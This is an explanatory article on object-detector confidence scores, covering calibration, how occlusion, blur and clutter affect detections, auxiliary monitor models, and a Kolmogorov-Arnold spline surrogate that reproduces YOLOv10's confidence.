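# Surrogate models that show when an object detector becomes unreliable under occlusion, blur and clutter

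## What does a detector's confidence score tell you?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns rectangular boxes around the things it recognises. Each box has a class label, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, robots, traffic cameras and medical imaging tools use detectors, and other software often acts on the score. For example, a car's planning software might brake for a pedestrian box with a score of 0.9 and ignore one with a score of 0.2.

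A detector's confidence score can stay high when the object is half hidden, blurred or surrounded by similar objects. Researchers have therefore built second models that run beside a detector and flag the outputs a system should not trust. For example, *YOLO with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and vision-language foundation models for interpretable object detection* (Impraimakis, Vazquez and Zhou, 2026) fits a small spline-based network to the scores of the YOLOv10 detector. To judge whether such a model helps, we first need to know where the score comes from and what it would mean for the score to be right.

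### From image to boxes

Detectors typically produce far more boxes than there are objects, then discard most of them. In the usual pipeline, described in *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020), the network first computes a fixed number of candidate boxes. For YOLOv10 with a 640 by 640 pixel image, that number is about 8,400, according to Impraimakis and colleagues. Each candidate has four numbers for its position and size, and a probability for every class the detector knows. Many designs add an objectness score, a rough estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object.

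Software then deletes every candidate box whose score is below a chosen threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object, so non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score and deletes all other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount. It then does the same with the highest-scoring box left, until it has kept or deleted every box.

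YOLOv10 does without this last step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the network with two output branches. One learns from several boxes per object, which gives the network a richer training signal, and the other learns from a single best box per object. At run time they keep only the second branch, which has learned to return one box per object.

Detectors also differ in what their scores include. Impraimakis and colleagues describe YOLOv10's confidence as objectness multiplied by class probability, so an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.8 give 0.72. Wang and colleagues, who designed YOLOv10, describe a classification branch and a box-fitting branch, and they train the classification score toward a target that depends on how well the predicted box overlaps the real one. A middling score from such a detector can reflect a poor class match or a loosely fitting box, and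 the score alone does not show which.

### Correct boxes, false positives and missed objects

The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a car fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67. If the detector's box were 50 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would drop to 5,000 / 15,000 = 0.33.

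A box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object. The first box above is therefore correct and the second is a false positive, even though both overlap a real car. An extra box on a car that already has a correct one is also a false positive. A real object with no matching box counts as missed.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a set of images contains 10 objects and the detector returns 12 boxes, 8 of them correct, precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.8. Raising the score threshold usually improves precision but can lower recall, because some of the deleted boxes may be correct. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area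 over all classes. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs that is the field's common benchmark, researchers usually also average over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Roboflow's *RF-DETR vs YOLO26*, a developer's page about its own product, gives an mAP of 59.9 for the largest version of RF-DETR, a newer detector than YOLOv10. That figure does not mean that 59.9% of the detector's boxes are correct.

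mAP also doesn't help much with choosing a score threshold. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) reports that a detector called ATSS returned an average of 86.4 boxes per image on COCO, where the average image had 7.3 objects. The surplus boxes had low scores and barely lowered mAP. The threshold that best balanced false positives, missed objects and poorly fitting boxes was near 0.30 for ATSS and near 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector. At those thresholds, both detectors returned about six boxes per image. The same thresholds would keep an ATSS box with a score of 0.5 but discard a Faster R-CNN box with that score.

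### Calibration

A confidence score works as a probability only if it matches how often the detector is right. If a detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.8 and 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that score. If only 65 are correct, it is overconfident by 0.15.

Detection calibration error (researchers write D-ECE, for detection expected calibration error) averages such gaps. One sorts the boxes into bins by score, takes the difference between mean score and precision in each bin, and weights each difference by the bin's share of all boxes:

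D-ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |mean score in bin − precision in bin|

Suppose the detector also outputs 300 boxes with a mean score of 0.40, of which 35% are correct, and 100 boxes with a mean score of 0.95, of which 90% are correct. The gap between mean score and accuracy is 0.15 for the 100 boxes above and 0.05 for each of the two new groups. The average gap, weighted by the number of boxes, is (100 × 0.15 + 300 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.05) / 500 = 0.07.

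Results conflict on which current detectors are best calibrated. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares several designs on driving scenes and reports consistently low calibration error for the YOLO family, higher error for Faster R-CNN (0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain), and the highest for the transformer-based detector DETR. On COCO, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports nearly the reverse order, with errors of 0.098 for YOLOv8-L, 0.015 for Faster R-CNN and 0.010 for RT-DETR-L, a later transformer-based model.

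Different images and model versions may explain part of this, but the choice of which boxes to count may explain a good deal more. Oksuz and colleagues added dummy boxes with a score of zero to a detector's output. A dummy box is never correct, so a score of zero is perfectly calibrated, and the measured calibration error fell although the detector had not changed. Real detectors also produce many boxes with near-zero scores. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues plotted five detectors, and the one with the worst calibration error when they counted boxes scoring above 0.30 had the best when they counted boxes above 0.70. A calibration figure is hard to interpret without its cut-off, and rankings of detectors by calibration deserve some suspicion.

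Poor calibration can be easy to correct without changing the detector. Kuzucu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector with a D-ECE of 0.128 on COCO. They used held-out labelled images to fit a rising curve from the detector's old scores to new ones, which cut the error to 0.013. When they fitted the curve on images from a different dataset, the error was 0.142, slightly worse than with no correction. The correction works for images like those used to fit it, but may fail on unusual ones.

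A detector's score can also be calibrated to different targets. D-ECE treats a box with an IoU of 0.51 and a box with an IoU of 0.95 as equally correct. Oksuz and colleagues proposed a stricter version in which the score has to match precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. Improving one measure can worsen the other, because a score cannot be both the probability that a box passes the 0.5 IoU threshold and a measure of how tightly the box fits. The same isotonic regression that cut Deformable DETR's D-ECE to 0.013 raised its error on the stricter measure from 0.132 to 0.157.

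### What "unreliable" can mean

People who call a detection unreliable may have quite different faults in mind, and much of the confusion about auxiliary models starts here.

The simplest fault is a box that has the wrong class or doesn't overlap any real object enough. Checking for this requires the ground truth for that one image.

Miscalibration is a property of a detector's scores across many boxes. In the example of 100 boxes scored at 0.8, of which 65 are correct, no single box is "miscalibrated" in any useful sense. A detector that scored every box at 0.65 and was right 65% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for picking out the bad boxes. Schubert and colleagues object to calibration as a remedy because it corrects scores statistically without settling whether a particular box is right. *Identifying Reliable Predictions in Detection Transformers*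 (2024) extends this criticism to the field's usual metrics, arguing that neither average precision nor D-ECE identifies which of a detector's predictions to rely on.

A third usage concerns predictability. Someone fits a second model to reproduce the detector's score from simpler inputs, and calls the detection unreliable when the two scores disagree. The absolute difference between them is the discrepancy, written Δ. The main attraction of Δ is that computing it takes no ground truth, so a system can do it at run time on every box. For the same reason, Δ doesn't measure whether either model is correct. If the detector labels a shadow as a person with a score of 0.9, and the second model has learned to give 0.9 as well, the discrepancy is zero even though the box is wrong. Δ can also be large for a correct box, as when the detector gives a high score to a real but oddly shaped vehicle and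 the second model predicts a low one. Only an experiment with ground truth can show whether large discrepancies tend to go with wrong boxes.

A missed object has no box and therefore no confidence score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that calibration measures have to treat such cases separately. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that a detector outputs no probability that a region, such as the road ahead, is free of objects, so there is nothing to recalibrate. Misses are common. Co-DETR, one of the most accurate of the 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared, found 77.3% of the objects in its COCO test images at its recommended thresholds. Nearly 90% of the boxes it returned were correct, but those boxes and their scores gave no sign of the other 22.7% of objects.

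### Second models and their alarms

An auxiliary model is a second model that runs beside a detector and estimates the detector's reliability. A surrogate model, the kind that produces Δ, learns to reproduce the detector's output and is evaluated by its fidelity, meaning how closely it does so. Other auxiliary models learn from the detector's mistakes. Schubert and colleagues trained one on detections with known answers to predict whether a box is correct (meta-classification) and another to predict its IoU (meta-regression). Others assess the whole image, using its blur or lighting or the detector's combined output, and some try to signal that the detector has missed an object. An auxiliary model is a monitor when a system uses it at run time to accept or flag a detection or an image.

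Most monitors output a number that is higher for more suspicious cases. Researchers usually measure how well that number works with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that the monitor gives a random bad case a higher number than a random good case, so guessing at random scores 0.5. Suppose a monitor gives three wrong boxes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four correct boxes 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The wrong box has the higher number in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one wrong and one correct box, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

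Oksuz and colleagues tested how well a detector's confidence scores separate images with familiar objects from images with none. For each image, they averaged one minus the confidence over the detector's three most confident boxes. With Faster R-CNN, this gave an AUROC of 0.94. When they summed over all boxes instead, AUROC fell to 0.21, which means the ranking was mostly reversed, probably because images full of familiar objects also yield more boxes to add up. The results also varied with the images used as bad cases. The averaging method reached 0.998 against close-up photographs of house numbers but only 0.84 against everyday scenes with unfamiliar objects. An AUROC always depends on the good and bad cases in the test, and easy bad cases make a monitor look better.

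To act on the number, a system needs an alarm threshold above which it flags the case. This is separate from the detector's score threshold, which decides whether a box appears at all. A lower alarm threshold catches more bad cases but also produces more false alarms, which are flags on cases the detector handled correctly. Whether that tradeoff is tolerable depends on how rare mistakes are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose a detector returns 1,000 boxes, of which 50 are wrong, and the monitor flags 80% of the wrong boxes and 10% of the correct ones. It raises 40 justified flags and 95 false alarms, so about 30% of its flags are justified. If 200 of the 1,000 boxes were wrong, the same monitor with the same AUROC would raise 160 justified flags and 80 false alarms, so two thirds of its flags would be justified.

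Setting the threshold also requires examples of failure, and developers often have few. Every image in Oksuz and colleagues' validation data contained familiar objects, so they made images without any by blacking out every labelled object. A conventional rule, which sets the threshold so that 95% of good images are accepted, scored 83.2% on their measure of correct accept-or-reject decisions. Choosing the threshold with the artificial images raised this to 87.7%. However, the bad images in this task contained none of the objects the detector was trained to find. It is much less obvious how to imitate a failure involving a half-hidden pedestrian in an otherwise ordinary street.

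## What do occlusion, blur and clutter do to detections and their scores?

Occlusion, blur and clutter all make objects harder to detect, but in different ways. Occlusion hides part of an object behind something else. Blur leaves the whole object in view but smears its edges and texture. Clutter can leave the object fully visible, but it adds things nearby that also match what the detector has learned to find. The three conditions cause different errors, and researchers grade them on different scales.

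### Occlusion

Occlusion leaves the detector with less visual information about an object, and whatever is in front adds its own edges and textures. When a pedestrian stands behind a parked car, the image shows a bumper where the legs should be.

Researchers usually grade occlusion by the fraction of the object that remains visible or the number of its visible pixels. The fraction is hard to measure in photographs because someone has to guess how far the object extends behind the obstacle. A simulator stores the position of every object, so researchers can count the pixels exactly. They can also paste something over a known part of an unobstructed object in a photograph.

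Occlusion can make a sensible box count as an error. Suppose a pedestrian is 100 pixels tall and a wall hides the lower 55. If the detector draws a perfect box around the visible part, but the annotators drew theirs around the whole person, the IoU is 0.45. Under the common threshold of 0.5, the box counts as a false positive and the pedestrian as a missed object. If the wall hid only 45 pixels, the IoU would be 0.55 and the detection would count as correct. Part of any measured drop in accuracy under occlusion may therefore come from whether the annotators included hidden parts in their boxes.

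Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, used the pasting method. They trained a small YOLO network on KITTI, a set of street photographs taken from a moving car, then edited the test images automatically. In one version, a package covered every pedestrian's upper body, as if the person were carrying it. In another, a brick wall covered them from the waist down. They also converted the images to grey-scale, with and without the package. They counted a detection as lost if it disappeared or its confidence fell by more than 0.5.

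| Test images | Average precision for pedestrians | Mean confidence | Frames that lost the detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.874 | 0.844 | – |
| Wall over lower body | 0.817 | 0.810 | 1.0% |
| Package over upper body | 0.791 | 0.704 | 8.3% |
| Grey-scale | 0.814 | 0.816 | 14.3% |
| Grey-scale and package | 0.784 | 0.698 | 26.8% |

Both obstacles covered about half of each person, but the package lowered the scores far more. The effect of covering half a person can therefore depend on which half remains visible. The last row also suggests that conditions can compound each other. With grey-scale and the package together, the detector lost 26.8% of frames, more than the 22.6% we'd expect if each had affected a separate set of frames.

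The mean confidences probably leave out frames with no detection, in which case they cover only the pedestrians that the detector still found. In grey-scale, one frame in seven lost its detection, yet the mean fell by only 0.028. If those frames had counted as zero, the others would have had to average 0.95, well above the 0.844 on the original images.

Henriksson and colleagues also trained one network on upper bodies alone and another on lower bodies alone. With the package in place, the lower-body network had a mean confidence of 0.766 and beat the full-body network in 60% of the test frames. They suggest running the half-body networks when the main network's score is low and treating a large disagreement between them as a sign of partial occlusion. That would make the extra networks auxiliary models, but the researchers didn't measure how often such a disagreement coincides with an error.

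The lower-body network also got slightly worse, with average precision falling from 0.845 to 0.787, even though the package covered none of the legs it was trained to detect. This fits the idea that an obstacle adds misleading evidence as well as hiding useful evidence, although a pasted picture may also disturb a detector in ways that a real package would not. The test covered only 314 images with pedestrians, and its detector is several generations old, so I put more weight on the difference between the two obstacles' effects than on the exact size of either drop.

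### Blur

Blur removes fine detail and leaves an object's rough shape, colour and position. An object blurs when it moves during the exposure or lies outside the lens's range of focus. A camera's software can also smooth away detail while reducing noise. In car cameras, ageing and temperature changes can push the lens out of focus, according to *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance* (2025).

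Defocus, motion blur and software smoothing can look alike but behave differently. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out that defocus depends on an object's distance and the lens aperture, motion blur depends on relative movement and shutter timing, and software smoothing is often uniform across the image. They warn that a detector may cope with artificial Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, but still fail on motion blur or defocus.

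Blur can also make boxes less accurate, because it turns an object's edges into wide gradients. The same shift in a box lowers IoU more for small objects. If blur moves a box sideways by 3 pixels, the IoU with the true box is 850 / 1,150 = 0.74 for a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, and 0.97 for a nearby pedestrian ten times as large in each direction. Both boxes pass the usual threshold of 0.5, but the distant pedestrian's box fails COCO's thresholds from 0.75 upwards, so mAP can fall even when the detector still finds every object.

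#### The common-corruption suite

Most tests of detectors on blurred images derive from the benchmark in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019). It applies many artificial corruptions to three existing detection datasets to produce Pascal-C, Coco-C and Cityscapes-C. The corruptions follow ImageNet-C, an earlier benchmark for image classifiers, and each has five severity levels. The standard detectors of the time fell to between 30% and 60% of their original performance on the corrupted images. Adding restyled versions of the training images made the detectors substantially more robust.

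The version that Becker and colleagues use has 19 corruptions, including five kinds of blur and four kinds of noise. The rest include fog, snow, changes of brightness and contrast, and heavy JPEG compression. None places one object in front of another or adds similar objects to the scene, so a good result on this suite is weak evidence of how a detector handles occlusion by other objects or clutter.

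The five levels are also less uniform than they look. Becker and colleagues measured how far each level changes COCO images, using several standard measures. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for ordinary 8-bit images is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error)

A lower PSNR means a larger change. LPIPS, another measure of change, compares the two images using the internal features of a neural network and rises as they become less alike.

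| Type of blur | PSNR at levels 1, 3 and 5 (dB) | LPIPS at levels 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 27.5, 22.9, 20.8 | 0.17, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Defocus | 24.6, 22.2, 20.7 | 0.28, 0.43, 0.53 |
| Motion | 23.8, 20.2, 18.5 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.46 |
| Zoom | 19.1, 17.8, 16.9 | 0.40, 0.43, 0.45 |

The mildest zoom blur changes an image more than the most severe Gaussian blur when measured by PSNR, but less when measured by LPIPS. For glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, level 2 has a slightly higher PSNR than level 1, meaning that it changes the image slightly less by that measure. Another toolkit, designed for research on perceived image quality, has its own "Gaussian blur" with five levels that don't match these. A claim that a detector works "up to blur level 3" therefore means little without the type of blur and the software.

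Even a careful measure of how much an image has changed doesn't show how hard the image is for a detector. Becker and colleagues present these figures as descriptions of the images, and they note that improving image quality can leave detection unchanged or make it worse. The measures also require the clean original for comparison. Researchers have that original when they add the blur themselves, but a car's camera captures only the blurred image.

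#### Accuracy and scores on corrupted images

Newer detectors still lose accuracy on the suite. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes a monitor for degraded images, tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on COCO images, each altered with one corruption from the suite. The mAP of all four detectors fell steadily as severity rose from 1 to 5. In separate tests of each corruption on YOLOv10, mAP fell with severity for most corruptions, but the size of the drop varied widely. The suite's corruptions generally did more harm than those from the image-quality toolkit at the same nominal level, which fits the suite's purpose as a stress test.

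mAP can miss a problem that matters in use, however. It depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, and Becker and colleagues kept every box with a score above 0.001. If blur halved every score, the ranking and the mAP would stay the same. A system that discards boxes below 0.5 would lose every object whose score had fallen from 0.8 to 0.4.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether confidence scores can be used to detect corrupted images. For variants of Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and DETR, they combined the scores of each image's three most confident boxes, much as Oksuz and colleagues did for unfamiliar objects. The RetinaNet variant with the best result at severity 5 had an AUROC of 0.53 at severity 1 and 0.78 at severity 5. The scores therefore hardly distinguish mildly corrupted images from clean ones, and they are imperfect even at distinguishing severely corrupted ones. The test covered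 the whole mix of corruptions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of blur. It also measured how well the scores identify corrupted images, not how well they identify incorrect boxes.

Severe corruption can cause a detector to output few boxes or none. A system that receives only this output then has no obvious way to tell a corrupted image of a busy street from a clear image of an empty one.

### Clutter

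Clutter adds objects that the detector can confuse with the target. If a robot looks for one can among twelve similar ones, the detector's best box may sit on the wrong can or enclose several at once. Clutter can also lead the detector to discard correct boxes. When two people stand close together, non-maximum suppression can delete one person's box as a duplicate of the other's. YOLOv10 avoids that step, but its network still has to learn which overlapping candidates belong to separate people.

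Researchers grade clutter by the number of similar objects, called distractors, and by their placement. Placement matters because a distractor in front of the target also occludes it, while one beside it may not. Adding objects to a pile changes both clutter and occlusion at once.

#### An experiment with two layouts

*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) used a robot simulator to separate the two conditions. It tested open-vocabulary detectors, which take a text description such as "milk carton" and search for matching regions. A robot could use the score to decide whether it can see the object it needs or should move its camera first.

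The target in the middle of each scene was a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce. The simulator added 3, 6, 9 or 12 other food items as distractors. In the frontal layout, these stood in an arc between the camera and the target and gradually hid it. In the ring layout, they stood evenly around the target. There were 25 random scenes for each combination of target and number of distractors.

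The study measured visibility from the scene's geometry, without using a detector. The simulator produced a second image that marked which object each pixel belonged to, and the study counted the target's pixels. A target counted as visible if it had at least 40 visible pixels, roughly a fifth of the 209 or so it typically had in the ring layout. The study compared this pixel count with the score of the detector's most confident box. For Grounding DINO, a widely used open-vocabulary detector, a score above 0.35 counted as a detection.

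The frontal layout gave these results for Grounding DINO:

| Distractors in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the target visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Mean confidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Scenes with a detection | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

Grounding DINO's score barely changed when the target was almost completely hidden. Among the scenes with 12 distractors and a hidden target, it still returned a detection in 91%. The study tested whether each detection had found the target by checking if its box had an IoU above 0.5 with a box around the target's visible pixels. The share of detections that passed fell from 29% with 3 distractors to zero with 12. The boxes that failed this test lay on distractors of the same category.

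In the ring layout, the detection rate fell from 100% to about 40% as the ring grew, even though the target stayed visible in every scene but one. The frontal layout had the same number of distractors and differed only in their placement. Confidence stayed high when the target disappeared and dropped when it was in plain view, so the score in these scenes did not indicate whether the target was occluded. A benchmark that uses a ring of objects to represent "occlusion" would measure the effect of crowding instead.

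The experiment shows that placement changes the score but does not fully explain why. He's explanation for the frontal result is that similar objects keep the score high when the target is hidden, but the ring contains similar objects too, and there the score fell. The frontal layout also adds clutter as well as occlusion. A cleaner test would hide the target behind objects of a different kind, as Henriksson and colleagues did with their package and wall. In that study, the detector's mean confidence fell from 0.844 to 0.704 with the package. A score may drop under occlusion when no similar object can take the target's place, but the two studies used such different detectors and scenes that this remains a guess.

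#### Other detectors and other scenes

Grounding DINO's confidence had the weakest correlation with the target's visibility, at 0.00 across scenes. The correlation was 0.45 for OWLv2, another open-vocabulary detector, and 0.25 for SAM 3, a model that outlines objects from a text prompt. With 3 distractors, OWLv2 and SAM 3 were much better than Grounding DINO at finding the target, and all of their confident detections were on it, but with 12 distractors none were.

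A positive correlation also didn't guarantee a useful threshold. OWLv2's mean score fell from 0.12 with 3 distractors to 0.04 with 12, and its AUROC for separating hidden from visible targets was 0.76, compared with 0.50 for Grounding DINO. But with its threshold set low enough to keep 95% of the scenes with a visible target, OWLv2 still returned a detection in 95% of the scenes with 12 distractors.

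Checking the position of the box helped little. A robot that has stored the target's last seen position can measure how far the new box lies from it. For OWLv2, this distance gave an AUROC of 0.72 when the stored position was perfect and 0.53 when it was off by a typical error of 10 pixels. The objects hiding the target stand almost exactly where the target should appear, so a box on one of them is also close to the expected position.

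Moving the camera worked better. With 12 distractors, the best of 24 alternative viewpoints raised the share of scenes with a visible target by 88 percentage points, from 12% to 100%. Judged by Grounding DINO's confidence, the gain was only 8 points, because the detector had already reported the target in most of the original views. In a separate test with 40 occluded scenes, the system located the target in every scene by combining three selected views, compared with 5% of scenes from the fixed view. However, the estimated position was within 10 cm of the true one in only 58% of scenes, and the study didn't measure whether a robot could then pick the object up.

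The result for Grounding DINO also held in other simulated scenes. With nine kinds of food item and a more random arrangement in front of the target, the share of scenes in which the target was visible fell from 52% to 16%, while mean confidence rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.51. The score seemed to depend more on what the object was than on how much of it was visible. Cream cheese was never visible from the fixed camera and scored about 0.60, while ketchup was visible in 88% of its scenes and scored about 0.39. In a second simulator, with 300 random piles of household objects, the correlation between confidence and visibility was 0.08.

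On real video, Grounding DINO's confidence did fall under occlusion. The test used 40 clips from DAVIS, a video collection in which annotators have outlined the main object in each frame. A frame counted as occluded if the object's visible area was less than 30% of its median for that clip. Mean confidence fell from 0.73 on fully visible objects to 0.53 on occluded frames, and the correlation between confidence and visible area was 0.29. Even so, the detector returned a detection in 99% of the 138 occluded frames, and 94% of those detections missed the tracked object.

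Similar objects can explain only some of these misses. Three clips, with 39 of the occluded frames, contained another object of the same category, and in those frames the box never landed on the right one. The other 99 frames came from six clips with a single object, and the box landed on it in 8% of those frames. The way the study scored overlap may be one reason. The DAVIS outlines cover only visible pixels, so if a quarter of a person is visible and the detector draws a good box around the whole person, the IoU is about 0.25 and the detection counts as a miss. Visible area also shrinks when an object moves away from the camera, even if nothing is in front of it. The 138 frames came from only nine clips, so the 94% figure is weak evidence about how often detectors confuse one object with another.

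The simulated results also have limits. The images were only 224 by 224 pixels, and the targets were tiny. Even when the target was fully visible, only 29% of Grounding DINO's detections had the box on the target, and the others often enclosed the whole group. Its score may therefore never have closely reflected how well it detected the target. None of the tested models was a conventional detector such as YOLOv10, which reports every object from a fixed list of classes rather than searching for a particular target.

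That last difference also changes what counts as an error. If a robot needs one specific soup can, a box around another can in front of it is useless. Under the usual rules for object detection, the same box is correct because it surrounds a real soup can, and its high score may be justified. The error is that the detector missed the hidden can behind it.

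## How does a spline surrogate of YOLO's confidence work?

Under occlusion or clutter, a detector's confidence score may fall, barely move or even rise, and the score alone does not show why. To look for the reason, Impraimakis and colleagues fitted a surrogate model that reproduces YOLOv10's confidence from a short numerical description of each box (*Scientific Reports*, June 2026). They treat a large gap between the surrogate's estimate and the detector's score as a warning.

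YOLOv10 returns boxes for the image, and software converts each box into seven numbers. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a type of neural network built from adjustable curves, estimates YOLOv10's confidence in each box from these numbers. The system accepts or rejects the box based on Δ, the difference between this estimate and YOLOv10's actual score. A separate model writes a caption for the whole image.

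### Seven numbers for each box

The first four numbers give the box's position (x and y), width and height, all as fractions of the image. A box 160 pixels wide in an image 640 pixels wide has a width of 0.25. The fifth number is YOLOv10's confidence score. The sixth is the class index, which runs from 0 to 79 and identifies one of COCO's 80 classes.

The seventh number, "relative image scale", probably describes the whole photograph and not the object. The authors define it as width times height divided by 640², which looks like the box's share of YOLOv10's 640 by 640 input, but the values they report fit the photograph's area better. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels gives 0.75 and one of 640 by 427 gives 0.667, and both figures appear as boundaries where the authors group detections by scale. Box areas would be far smaller, since a box of medium width and height in their data covers about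 4% of the image.

The surrogate does not receive the image, and none of its inputs measures blur, the visible fraction of an object or the number of similar objects nearby. These conditions can affect the surrogate only by changing the box, class or score that YOLOv10 returns.

The surrogate takes YOLOv10's confidence as its fifth input and also learns to reproduce it. A model that copied this input would have a discrepancy, Δ, of zero for every box, so Δ measures how far the trained surrogate's output departs from that confidence.

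### The theorem behind the network

KANs take their name from a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. They proved that addition and functions of a single input are enough to build any continuous function of several inputs over a bounded range. The construction applies a one-input function to each input and adds the results. It does this several times with different functions, passes each sum through a further one-input function, and adds everything up:

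f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + φ_q2(x₂) + … + φ_qn(xₙ)), summed over q = 1 to 2n + 1

With seven inputs, this means 15 outer functions (Φ) and 105 inner ones (φ).

Multiplication shows how the construction works. The product of a box's width w and height h seems to need both numbers at once, but it equals

w × h = ((w + h)² − (w − h)²) / 4

For a width of 0.5 and a height of 0.4, this gives (0.81 − 0.01) / 4 = 0.20. The inner functions only copy an input or reverse its sign, and the outer functions square the sums. Without the outer functions, we'd have only a function of width plus a function of height, which can't equal the product for all widths and heights.

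In *KAN* (2024), the paper that introduced the modern form of these networks, Liu, Wang and colleagues note that the theorem's one-input functions can be jagged or even fractal, so a network may be unable to learn them. They argue, however, that most functions of practical interest are smoother and simpler than the worst case. They also let the network have any number of layers instead of the theorem's two. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Liu's first two-layer prototypes had performed poorly on the scientific tasks he had in mind. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes the design as only loosely inspired by the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a small network of smooth curves can reproduce YOLOv10's confidence, so this has to be tested.

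In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies its input by a learned number, and each node applies a fixed function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve to its input, and the nodes only add the results. However, *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) points out that ordinary networks can also have learnable node functions, and that researchers had already used splines for this purpose.

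*KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up to Liu and colleagues' paper, acknowledges a debate over whether KANs outperform ordinary networks. As surrogates, however, KANs are attractive mainly because a person can plot each curve and see what it does.

### Cubic B-splines

The curves in the surrogate are B-splines, which consist of smoothly joined polynomial pieces. Impraimakis and colleagues chose a grid of 5, which divides an input's range into five intervals, and a spline order of 3, which makes the curve a cubic polynomial on each interval. Neighboring pieces meet at points called knots, where they have the same height, slope and curvature.

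Training doesn't adjust the polynomials directly. Each spline is a weighted sum of fixed, bump-shaped basis functions, and training changes only the weights, or coefficients. The number of bumps equals the number of intervals plus the order, as *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) sets out, so here there are eight:

spline(x) = c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + … + c₈B₈(x)

Suppose an input runs from 0 to 1, with evenly spaced knots at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.4, only three of the bumps are above zero, with heights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If their coefficients are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the curve's height there is 0.2 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.5. Raising the middle coefficient to 0.8 lifts the curve at 0.4 to 0.7. The lift shrinks with distance from 0.4 and disappears above 0.8.

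With only five intervals, a single coefficient can affect most of the range, which keeps the curves smooth but rules out sharp steps. This is reasonable for width, since a slightly wider box should usually get a similar score. It suits the class index less well because the class numbers are arbitrary labels. The curve has to give similar values to classes with neighbouring numbers, even if YOLOv10 scores them very differently, and eight coefficients cannot set a separate level for each of 80 classes.

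Liu and colleagues' original design also adds a fixed smooth function to each spline. It moves the knots during training because a spline covers only a bounded range and a layer's inputs can drift outside it. The formula that Impraimakis and colleagues give for their surrogate contains only the splines.

### The surrogate's formula

The surrogate has layer sizes of 7, 16 and 1, meaning seven inputs, 16 hidden units and one output. A separate spline connects each input to each hidden unit, which makes 7 × 16 = 112 splines with 896 coefficients in total. Impraimakis, Vazquez and Zhou (2026), in *YOLOv10 with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and vision-language foundation models for interpretable object detection*, the preprint of the same study, write the estimated confidence ĉ as

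ĉ = Σⱼ wⱼ × (Σₖ sⱼₖ(xₖ)), with j from 1 to 16 and k from 1 to 7

Here xₖ is one of the seven inputs, sⱼₖ is the spline that connects it to hidden unit j, and wⱼ is that unit's learned weight. Each hidden unit adds up seven spline values, and the output is a weighted sum of the 16 units.

Since the formula only weights and adds the spline values, we can regroup the terms by input:

ĉ = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₇(x₇), where gₖ(xₖ) = Σⱼ wⱼ × sⱼₖ(xₖ)

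The 112 splines therefore add up to seven curves, one for each input. A weighted sum of splines on the same grid is also a spline on that grid. If all 16 splines for an input share a grid, eight coefficients describe their combined curve, and 56 describe the whole surrogate. In that case, the 16 hidden units make the surrogate no more flexible than seven single splines would be.

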